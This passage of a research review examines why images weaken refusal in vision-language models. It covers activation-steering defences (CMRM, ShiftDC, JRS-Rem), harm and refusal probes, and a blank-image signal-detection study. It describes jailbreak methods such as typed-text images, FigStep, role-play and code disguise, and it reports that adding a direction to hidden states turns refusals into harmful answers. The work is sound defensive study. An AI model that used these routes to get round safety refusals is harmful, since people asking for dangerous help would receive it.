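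The sample-level version has a simple consequence when the user's image is itself blank and α is 1. The correction then gives

h(blank) − [h(blank) − h(text)] = h(text)

In this case CMRM replaces the state at the last position with the state from the text-only run. Copying a state from one run into another is called activation patching. If refusals return, the state at the last position carries the image's effect on refusal. Patching removes the whole shift caused by the image, so it can't show which part of the shift was responsible.

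Zou and colleagues wanted to remove only the part that concerns safety. Their method, ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration), splits the shift m into a component along the safety axis and a remainder:

m = x(image) − x(text)

safety-relevant part = (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

corrected state = x(image) − safety-relevant part

The remainder is at right angles to s, and ShiftDC leaves it alone because it should contain what the image shows. Take a text state of (−2, 1), an image state of (1, 4) and a safety axis of (1, 0). The steps are:

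1. The shift is (1, 4) − (−2, 1) = (3, 3).
2. Its part along the safety axis is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 3).
3. The corrected state is (1, 4) − (3, 0) = (−2, 4).

The image had moved the request from −2 to 1 on the safety axis, so it looked harmless. The correction returns it to −2 and leaves the other coordinate at 4. CMRM would change both coordinates. If a blank image moved the same text state to (0, 3), the shift would be (2, 2), and CMRM with α = 1 would subtract that from (1, 4) to get (−1, 2).

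ShiftDC's corrected state always has the same position on the safety axis as the text-only version, while the rest of the state comes from the image version. The correction therefore depends heavily on the quality of the caption. If the caption in the example had missed the hazard, the text state might have been (2, 1). The shift would then be (−1, 3), and the corrected state would be (2, 4), which looks even safer than the uncorrected (1, 4). ShiftDC also removes shifts in the other direction, even when an image rightly makes a request look more dangerous than its caption did.

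Guo and colleagues estimate the drift direction and counteract it with a fixed strength. They report that this restores separability along the refusal direction and makes the model safer. At first this seems to conflict with the arithmetic, because subtracting one vector d from two states leaves their difference as it was:

(h₁ − d) − (h₂ − d) = h₁ − h₂

If every state receives the same correction, any new separation between states has to arise in later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so they may treat two states quite differently once both are back in a familiar range. Guo and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call self-rectification. After the correction, the model recovers its ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as the computation continues through the layers. They use this recovery as an internal sign of how strongly the model represents an input as harmful,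 and their full method, ReGap, uses that sign to adjust the strength of the correction for each input.

This is the best support in the three studies for the idea that out-of-range states cause the failure. A uniform correction contains no information about which requests are harmful. It could make a model refuse more of everything, but if it makes harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart, the later layers must still have been able to separate them. ShiftDC cannot provide this kind of evidence, because its correction for each request includes a judgment, taken from the caption, of whether that request is harmful. The clear separation between harmful and harmless requests in Zou and colleagues' plots after correction means little for the same reason, since the method had just moved each state to the position of its text-only version on the safety axis.

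CMRM and ShiftDC also differ in which layers are best to edit. In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CMRM did best when it edited all 32 layers, leaving 4.3% of replies unsafe, compared with 16.9% when it edited only layers 5 to 24. ShiftDC worked best from the middle layers onwards and worst when it started at the first layer. Zou and colleagues suggest that early layers do not yet contain a clear safety direction, which would be a problem for ShiftDC but not for CMRM.

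### Safety and usefulness after correction

The sample-level version of CMRM nearly eliminated unsafe replies on VLSafe. LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate answers about photographs, and ScienceQA measures accuracy on science questions:

| Model | Unsafe replies, VLSafe | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% → 3.2% | 79.2 → 77.3 | 68.0 → 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% → 0.8% | 89.7 → 89.6 | 73.1 → 72.7 |
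| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% → 1.5% | 92.3 → 91.4 | 66.7 → 66.1 |

The dataset-level version, which needs less computation, left 1.9% to 5.4% of replies unsafe. A vector computed from VLSafe alone also reduced unsafe replies to the user-written prompts from 21.5% to 6.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the correction is not specific to one set of requests.

On the user-written prompts, the sample-level version reduced unsafe replies to 4.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.1% in ShareGPT4V. Without an image, the same models gave unsafe replies to 12.7% and 10.2% of these prompts. A correction that only undid the effect of the image should have stopped near the text-only rate, so part of the improvement may come from a lower refusal threshold. Neither usefulness test was designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could easily have missed a rise in over-refusal. Liu and colleagues found that with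 α above 1, unsafe replies sometimes fell further, but the answers became less useful. At α = 2, the correction moved the states well past the text range.

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which is a cruder measure than a judge model. The table gives attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and scores on MM-Vet, a test of visual skills:

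| Model | MM-SafetyBench, text only | With a picture | With typed text in the image | FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% → 38.0% | 69.3% → 39.7% | 62.4% → 8.5% | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% → 40.5% | 72.0% → 43.3% | 12.5% → 6.3% | 20.4 → 20.5 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% → 37.1% | 69.0% → 41.7% | 28.7% → 9.2% | 33.9 → 33.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% → 43.0% | 74.4% → 45.4% | 25.3% → 8.4% | 40.9 → 39.7 |

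In the fifth model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, the rate with typed text fell from 60.5% to 32.1%.

The corrected rates on MM-SafetyBench still look high because five of its 13 categories cover topics such as legal and financial advice, which these models answer almost every time, with or without an image. In the other eight categories, which cover plainly harmful content, ShiftDC cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's average success rate with typed-text images from about 53% to about 10%. Here too, the corrected rate was below the text-only rate, which was about 22%.

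Three of the four models in the table complied less often when the question came with an ordinary picture than when it was text only, and Qwen-VL's rate hardly changed. The large increases in compliance came from images containing typed text. If images generally moved requests to the safe side, ordinary pictures should have raised compliance too. The comparison is imperfect because the text questions also differ between the versions, but it suggests that something about typed text in images accounts for much of the vulnerability.

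Zou and colleagues also tested a version of ECSO, an older defence, that discards the image and gives the model only a caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the attack success rate to 43.0% with typed-text images and 9.7% with FigStep. ShiftDC's rates were close, at 39.7% and 8.5%, as we would expect if most of its safety benefit comes from its caption. ShiftDC has a clearer advantage in usefulness, since it kept the MM-Vet score at 30.4, while the caption-only defence lowered it from 30.5 to 25.4.

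Zou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking the corrected models whether ordinary, harmless requests were harmful. The share of wrong answers rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But the requests were standard questions about images, and a model can pass this test and still refuse harmless requests that mention weapons or drugs, so independent re-tests of these corrections need to include such requests.

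The method of Guo and colleagues had an attack success rate of 17.1% on the image requests of Omni-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark for several input types. Its accuracy was 50.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Without the uncorrected model's scores for comparison, these figures do not show how much the correction contributed. The paper reports a significant gain in safety without a loss of general ability.

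### From a difference to a cause

A difference of means shows that two groups of states are in different places, but almost any change to the input will produce one, whether or not the change has anything to do with refusal. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), an unrelated study with a similar title, illustrates the problem in guard models, which screen requests for danger. Fine-tuning, rather than an image, moved the states in these models. WildGuard's states moved less than those of any other fine-tuned model, yet its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. The distance between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk from 11.0 to 7.9. In another model, Granite Guardian, a repair method undid only 37% of the movement, yet the model went back to refusing 75% of the time because harmful and harmless requests were well separated again. In these models, the separation between the groups predicted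 refusal better than the distance the states had moved. The same may be true of images, which would favour Guo and colleagues' focus on separability over Liu and colleagues' focus on the shift as a whole.

Training experiments also suggest that the gap between image and text states matters. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* (2025) describes an earlier and different method that is also called ReGap. It narrows the gap while the model learns to connect images with text, without using any safety data. It improved LLaVA-1.5's safety on harmful prompts by up to 16.3%, and lowered the unsafe rate by up to 24.3% with other training data and models. Because the method never shows the model how to refuse, these results are reasonable evidence that the gap contributes to the failure. However, retraining changes much else in a model, so the improvement could have other causes.

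A more serious problem for ShiftDC's account is that adding the image in MM-SafetyBench also removes the harmful words from the question. If the model then complies, the image may have shifted its hidden states, the model may have failed to connect the picture with the question, or it may have learned to refuse mainly on the basis of words. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* supports the last explanation. When a harmful image accompanied a benign question, nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time. When the image contained harmful text instead, refusal rates were between 10% and 60%. Some of those benign questions may have deserved an answer, but the results suggest that refusal depends far more on harmful words than on harmful pictures. Moving the harm from the words to a picture would then reduce refusals even if the image had no general effect on the hidden states.

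The VLSafe results avoid this confound because the harmful words stay in place, and they still show a large effect in LLaVA and ShareGPT4V. However, CMRM and ShiftDC, like other steering tests, might restore refusal regardless of why it had failed. A stricter test instead adds the image's shift to a text-only request and checks whether refusal changes as it does with the real image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports such a test in one model, where adding the shift raised refusals and removing it lowered them.

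## Probing whether the model still recognises harm

An image can lower the refusal reading because the model no longer recognises the harm in a request, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of harm that does not depend on refusal. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues cannot serve as this measure. It is defined by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and chat models mostly refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal.

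### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a separate harm signal in text-only chat models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests without the fixed marker that normally follows the user's text, even though the request itself was unchanged. This suggests that part of the refusal forms at the marker, after the model has read the whole request.

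They therefore compared the last position of the request with the last position of the whole input. At each one they formed two reference clusters, from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell closer to:

| Mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the input |
|---|---|---|
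| Harmful, but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the request, the model's hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, but at the end of the input they group by whether the model goes on to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the second pattern: the last position might also encode harm, and the model might have misjudged how harmful some of the requests were.

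To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request, by subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals could not tell the two apart. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no:

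| Request | Unsteered answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The most informative result is in the bottom right cell, where adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that the request is harmless. If the direction encoded harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". The direction seems to promote words of denial, whatever the question. A reader commenting on a post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer, not a refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its function, and that it may work by directly eliciting the words models use to refuse. This leaves some doubt about what the refusal direction means, but the harmfulness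 and refusal directions clearly do different things.

A model can therefore register harm without refusing, because the harm signal still has to affect the later positions. Some text attacks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, and retraining a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harm signal alone. On harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to screen for danger.

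In other failures, the model does fail to recognise harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of text attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Role-play lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising it as code lowered both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal returned, strongly after role-play and rewording and more weakly after code. The rewording result is hard to explain simply, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was raised.

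### Refused and answered requests with images

The main argument that vision-language models recognise harm and still answer comes from Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. Zou and colleagues, who hold the rival view, used material that pairs an innocuous question with a harmful picture. Wei, Li and colleagues object that rewriting the question may itself change the model's behaviour, and that a picture can show a bomb far more clearly than fraud. They therefore kept the harmful words in the request. Adding a blank image to requests from HADES, a benchmark of 750 harmful requests, increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers by 28.13%. They do not state whether this is a relative increase, but 28.13% is 211 out of 750, which suggests percentage points.

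Wei and colleagues collected 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench and 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training data. They ran them through LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B and sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered. They then examined the model's state at the last position. In LLaVA's layer 19, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second direction separated the harmful inputs the model refused from those it answered. In the middle and deep layers, linear probes could tell harmless, refused and answered inputs apart almost perfectly. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. They concluded that the image moves a request into a distinct state in which the model recognises the harm but does not refuse, and called this the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis.

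To measure the movement, they computed a direction of length 1 from the refused group to the answered group:

d = (mean(answered) − mean(refused)) / ‖mean(answered) − mean(refused)‖

Both groups are harmful, so much of what they share as harmful requests should cancel out. The next step takes the modality-induced shift Δh, with the same words alone as the text-only version, and measures how far it runs along d:

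s = Δh · d

A positive s means the image moved the request towards the answered group. Dividing s by the length of Δh gives the cosine similarity between the shift and d. This similarity was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Refused requests had smaller values than answered ones.

The picture's content also mattered. HADES supplies five generated pictures for each request. With the wording unchanged, pictures that matched the request more closely produced a larger s and more harmful answers. Covering the pictures with noise reduced both. Liu and colleagues had found that photographs had little more effect than a blank image, but they used ordinary photographs that did not illustrate the harm.

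### Removing the movement along d

The correction that follows from this analysis, JRS-Rem, acts when the model is about to produce the first word of its reply. In each layer where the cosine exceeds 0.2, it removes the part of the shift that lies along d:

corrected state = h(image) − s d

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8), the state for the words alone is (1, 2), and the image moves it to (6, 2). The shift is (5, 0), so its projection onto d, s, is 3 and its cosine with d is 0.6. JRS-Rem subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (4.2, −0.4). The state's projection onto d is now 2.2, the same as for the words alone. Correcting one layer in isolation always restores this value. JRS-Rem therefore closely resembles ShiftDC, but its axis comes from the model's own refusals and answers, and its reference point is the user's text instead of a caption.

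The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after correction, for images that combine a generated picture with typed text. RedTeam2K is a third set of openly harmful requests.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
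| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

Qwen3-VL seldom gave harmful answers even without the correction, so on these requests the problem is largely limited to older models. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three judges rated it harmful. Every other reply counted as a refusal, even if it was only evasive or confused.

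The correction hardly affected usefulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on ScienceQA and MME stayed the same, because ordinary requests rarely trigger the correction. But these benchmarks, like those used for CMRM and ShiftDC, don't measure over-refusal.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether d itself was responsible. On HADES, removing half of the movement along d lowered LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. They then took harmful requests that the model had refused and added the average movement of those it had answered. This turned 79.9% of the refusals into harmful answers, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. The image and the words stayed the same throughout, so these results are strong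 evidence that d controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

It is much weaker evidence that recognition survives. The model may have refused the requests in which it detected the most harm, in which case d would run partly from more detected harm to less. Asking the model the question that Zhao and colleagues used would help test this. If the model still answered "Certainly" with d added to a refused request, d would change refusal without changing the judgement of harm.

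Another result fits the hypothesis poorly. JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 67.0% to 35.3% on a version of HADES with harmless wording, where only the image conveys the harm. The reference point is a harmless question, so the correction cannot be restoring a refusal that the words alone would have triggered. It may instead be pushing these requests towards refusal.

### Separation by outcome, and warnings in answers

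A direction computed from two groups of hidden states will always separate those groups to some extent. Suppose each state is 4,096 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and someone splits 100 such states at random into two groups of 50. The group averages will be about √(4,096 × 2/50) ≈ 12.8 apart, and the groups will look perfectly separated along the line between those averages, although they have no real difference.

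Wei and colleagues avoided this error by excluding the requests used to compute d from the evaluation. Directions computed from different datasets were also similar, with cosines above 0.7, and a direction computed from one category of harm in HADES worked almost as well on the other four. So d is a real and fairly general feature of these models. But, as with Zou and colleagues' sorting by outcome, the activations at the last position have to differ between refused and answered requests, whatever made the model refuse or answer.

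To test whether the model recognises harm, a probe has to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, but here the two groups also differed in other ways. The harmless inputs were ordinary questions from LLaVA's training data, while the harmful ones came with generated pictures and typed phrases. A probe could separate them by the look of the images or the style of the request. Zou and colleagues used the same kinds of image in both groups, and their retrained probe reached only about 65% accuracy. Their requests also lacked harmful words, so we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy comes from matching the images.

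The warnings in harmful answers are more direct evidence, but Wei and colleagues counted them with a list of keywords. Some keywords, such as "illegal" and "unethical", suggest recognition, but the list also includes phrases that can occur in any set of instructions, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In the paper's own example of a harmful answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection, although the answer ends with a real warning that the activity is illegal. Even a real warning only shows that the model registered the harm by the time it wrote the warning, and Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal can be missing at the end of the request and appear during the answer.

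*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a better measure, in which an AI judge decides whether a reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and, in a separate call, whether it withholds the requested help. This distinguishes replies that help with a harmful request while recognising the hazard from those that treat the request as ordinary. It also identifies "blind" refusals, which show no sign that the model understood the danger. A single safety score would count these as successes.

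### Reading refusal before the reply

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, read a safety signal from the hidden states without training a probe. At its final layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying W to an earlier layer shows which tokens that layer already favours. Jiang and colleagues compiled a list of 20 tokens, starting from the models' refusals of harmful image-and-text requests, and represented it as a vector v with a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other. The reading at layer l is

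F(l) = cos(W h(l), v)

where h(l) is the state at the last position. With six harmful and six harmless examples, they identified the range of layers in which the two groups differed more than in the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B these were layers 16 to 29. The detector adds up the readings over this range and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold, all before the model has written anything.

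They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | XSTest, text | FigStep, text | FigStep, images | MM-SafetyBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

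The detector's almost perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench may partly reflect the style of the inputs, because the harmless examples were everyday questions from MM-Vet. Scores were clearly lower on XSTest, which is a harder test because many of its harmless requests contain alarming words. FigStep requests were easier to detect as text than as images. This would fit a weaker safety signal when an image carries the request, but the harmless examples also differed between the two versions.

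Jiang and colleagues also tracked the reading across the layers. It was strong for direct harmful requests, with or without a related picture. It was weaker and peaked later for indirectly worded requests, and it peaked later still when a generated picture was present. Later peaks were correlated with more harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra layers to combine the image with the text, which leaves fewer layers for a refusal to develop. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational.

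The reading is also ambiguous because its word list mixes words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with words about harm, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal". A high reading followed by a harmful answer could mean that the model recognised the danger or that it was close to refusing. In the only intervention on these layers, which concerned refusal, scaling up their weights by 10% raised the number of harmless but alarming requests that LLaVA rejected from 33 to 47. HiddenDetect is therefore good evidence that a usable warning signal exists before the reply, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model has lost recognition of harm or its refusal has been suppressed.

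### What a probe can establish

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021) identifies this as a main limitation of probing in the review *Probing Classifiers*. It arises because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished. In one experiment described in the review, a probe could recover a property even from a model whose training task didn't require that property.

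Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 text models. These included base models, instruction-tuned models and models whose refusal had been removed. Because the classifier worked on all three kinds, a successful probe on a model that has answered a harmful request does little to explain why the model answered.

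A probe may also be detecting something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on text models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29.0% of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On such requests from AdvBench, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was right only 20.6% of the time because it classified most of them as harmful. When the researchers also rephrased the innocent requests, accuracy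 rose to 96.0%.

These results are stronger evidence against the probes than against the models. A probe learns whichever difference is easiest to find in its training data, so it may rely on phrasing even when the model represents harm properly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more mixed results. Probes clearly did better than a classifier based on words alone on requests designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

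This is a particular problem for Wei and colleagues' hypothesis, because their requests always contain the harmful words. Their probes may detect only traces of those words at the last position. A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar wording and the same image. It would measure harm both at the last position and at the end of the user's text, where Zhao and colleagues found it.

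### Harm in words and harm in pictures

When the harm is in the words, images probably don't generally hide it from the model. The text-only experiments establish that a model's recognition of harm and its refusal can vary separately, and the warnings suggest that something similar happens in at least some answers to requests with images. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that a blank image leaves the encoding of the request's words unchanged and acts on the final decision. That result supports the hypothesis more directly than a probe at the last position does, although a blank image cannot change the meaning of a request.

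A picture with content may change the model's judgement of harm, even when every harmful word is still readable. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found that in about half the cases where a harmful image turned Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal into an answer, the model explicitly referred to the image before complying. The model may have taken the request as a question about the picture and judged it less harmful for that reason.

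It remains plausible that the model fails to recognise harm when only the picture conveys it. The weak results of Zou and colleagues' retrained probe support this claim, and Wei and colleagues' main experiments barely test it because they kept the harm in the words. Wei and colleagues also found warnings for requests with harmless wording, but they counted them using the same loose list of keywords. A model may also identify what is in a picture but misjudge the danger, and a probe for harm at the last position could not distinguish this from failing to see what is there.

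## Controlled tests with a blank image

A blank image contains no hazard to recognise and no scene that could change what a request means. If adding one changes how often a model refuses, the cause must be the presence of an image or the extra length it adds to the input. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tests this in 17 open models from nine families. The researchers ran the five models that can write out their reasoning before answering with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

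The researchers tested each setting with 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentions an image. They sent every request in five ways: as text alone, with a plain white image, with one everyday photograph, with one of twenty photographs in rotation, and with a long passage of neutral filler text instead of an image. The image came after the request in 19 settings and before it in Pixtral-12B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gemma 4 31B, which was not one of the tested models, judged whether each reply was a refusal. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with it on 95.3% of the text-only and blank-image replies.

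The requests come from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for measuring over-refusal. Cui and colleagues had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five that sound risky but are harmless. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. The 1,319 harmless requests are a hard subset that several leading models of the time had refused. One is about how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote are actually harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse harmful requests.

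This difficulty makes the set useful here because it leaves room for refusal rates in most settings to rise or fall. With text alone, refusal rates on the harmless requests ranged from 3.5% to 87.4% across settings.

### Measuring the refusal threshold

A jury that starts to convict more guilty defendants may have become better at recognising guilt, or it may be convicting more people in general. To find out which, we also need to look at how often it convicts innocent defendants. Signal detection theory turns this comparison into two numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite an analysis in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

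Applied to refusal, the theory assumes that each request produces some internal value and that the model refuses when the value exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests tend to produce higher values, but the two groups overlap. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The number d′ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, so a higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The criterion c is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. The study reports the threshold shift as c with text alone minus c with the image, so a positive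 shift means that the model refuses more readily with the image.

Qwen3-VL-2B became much stricter with a blank image:

| | Text only | Blank image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90.1% | 96.8% | +6.7 points |
| z(H) | 1.29 | 1.85 | +0.56 |
| Harmless requests refused | 40.0% | 74.1% | +34.1 points |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.65 | +0.90 |
| d′ | 1.54 | 1.20 | −0.34 |
| c | −0.52 | −1.25 | −0.73 |

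The threshold shift of +0.73 is the average of the two changes in z, and the change in d′ is the difference between them. The two changes are much closer on the z scale than in percentage points, where the refusal rate rose five times as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones. The rate for harmful requests started at 90%, so it had little room to rise. The image made this model more likely to refuse both kinds of request and somewhat worse at telling them apart.

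One of the two LLaVA versions, the "Clean" checkpoint, moved the other way. Its refusal rate fell from 61.8% to 29.3% on harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% on harmless ones. Both values of z fell by about 0.85, so the threshold shift is −0.85 and d′ stayed at 1.1. The model separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but it answered far more of both.

These numbers measure behaviour and do not show what changed inside the model. If an image lowers the internal value of every request by the same amount, refusal rates change as they would if the threshold had risen instead. A "threshold shift" can therefore come from a uniform movement of hidden states along the refusal direction. A fall in d′ corresponds to the other possibility discussed earlier, in which harmful and harmless requests move closer together.

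The formulas also assume that both groups' values follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers cannot confirm this, and that if the assumption is wrong, d′ will vary with the threshold even when the overlap between the groups stays the same. Small changes in d′ that accompany a large threshold shift may therefore mean little. The researchers added a check that does not need this assumption, comparing how many requests in each set a model newly refused with how many it newly answered. Qwen3-VL-2B newly refused about twelve harmless requests for every one it newly answered.

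### Stricter and looser models

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, where "clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven looser. The remaining five showed no clear shift. The table gives a selection:

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% |
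| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | +0.03 (unclear) | −0.19 | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
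| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% |

The result does not depend much on the choice of interval or judge. With a stricter interval that allows for 22 comparisons, 16 of the 17 shifts remain clear. The second judge found 18 clear shifts, and the two judges agreed on the direction of all 16 that both found clear. In 14 settings, separate checks of the harmful and harmless requests both showed a clear change, always in the same direction.

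The change in d′ was less consistent. d′ fell in eight settings and rose in three, and the change was unclear in the other 11. The threshold shift was larger than the change in d′ in 16 of the 22 settings. By the formulas, this happens only when both groups move in the same direction on the z scale and neither moves more than three times as far as the other. This is fair evidence that the image acts mostly on refusal in general.

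Pixtral-12B is an exception among the settings the study counts as looser. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by half while its refusals of harmless ones hardly changed, so it mostly became worse at telling the two apart. Testing only harmful requests would not have distinguished Pixtral from Clean LLaVA, because both refused far fewer of them. In the LLaVA checkpoint, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. That fall alone could have come from a moved threshold, or from d′ dropping from 1.1 to under 0.3 with refusals of harmless requests still at 20.9%. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 4.8%, which rules out the second explanation.

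Liu and colleagues' comparison of photographs and blank images has the same ambiguity because it used only harmful requests. They found that a blank image raises unsafe replies in LLaVA. A moved refusal threshold and a lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would explain this equally well, though the result for the closely related Clean checkpoint makes a moved threshold more likely. Testing only harmful requests can also miss an effect altogether. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests by less than two points and refusals of harmless requests by 27 points.

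The judge recorded only whether a model refused, so some of the new answers to harmful requests may have contained nothing dangerous. The 32.5-point fall in refusals for the Clean checkpoint, the largest in the study, is therefore an upper limit on the rise in harmful answers.

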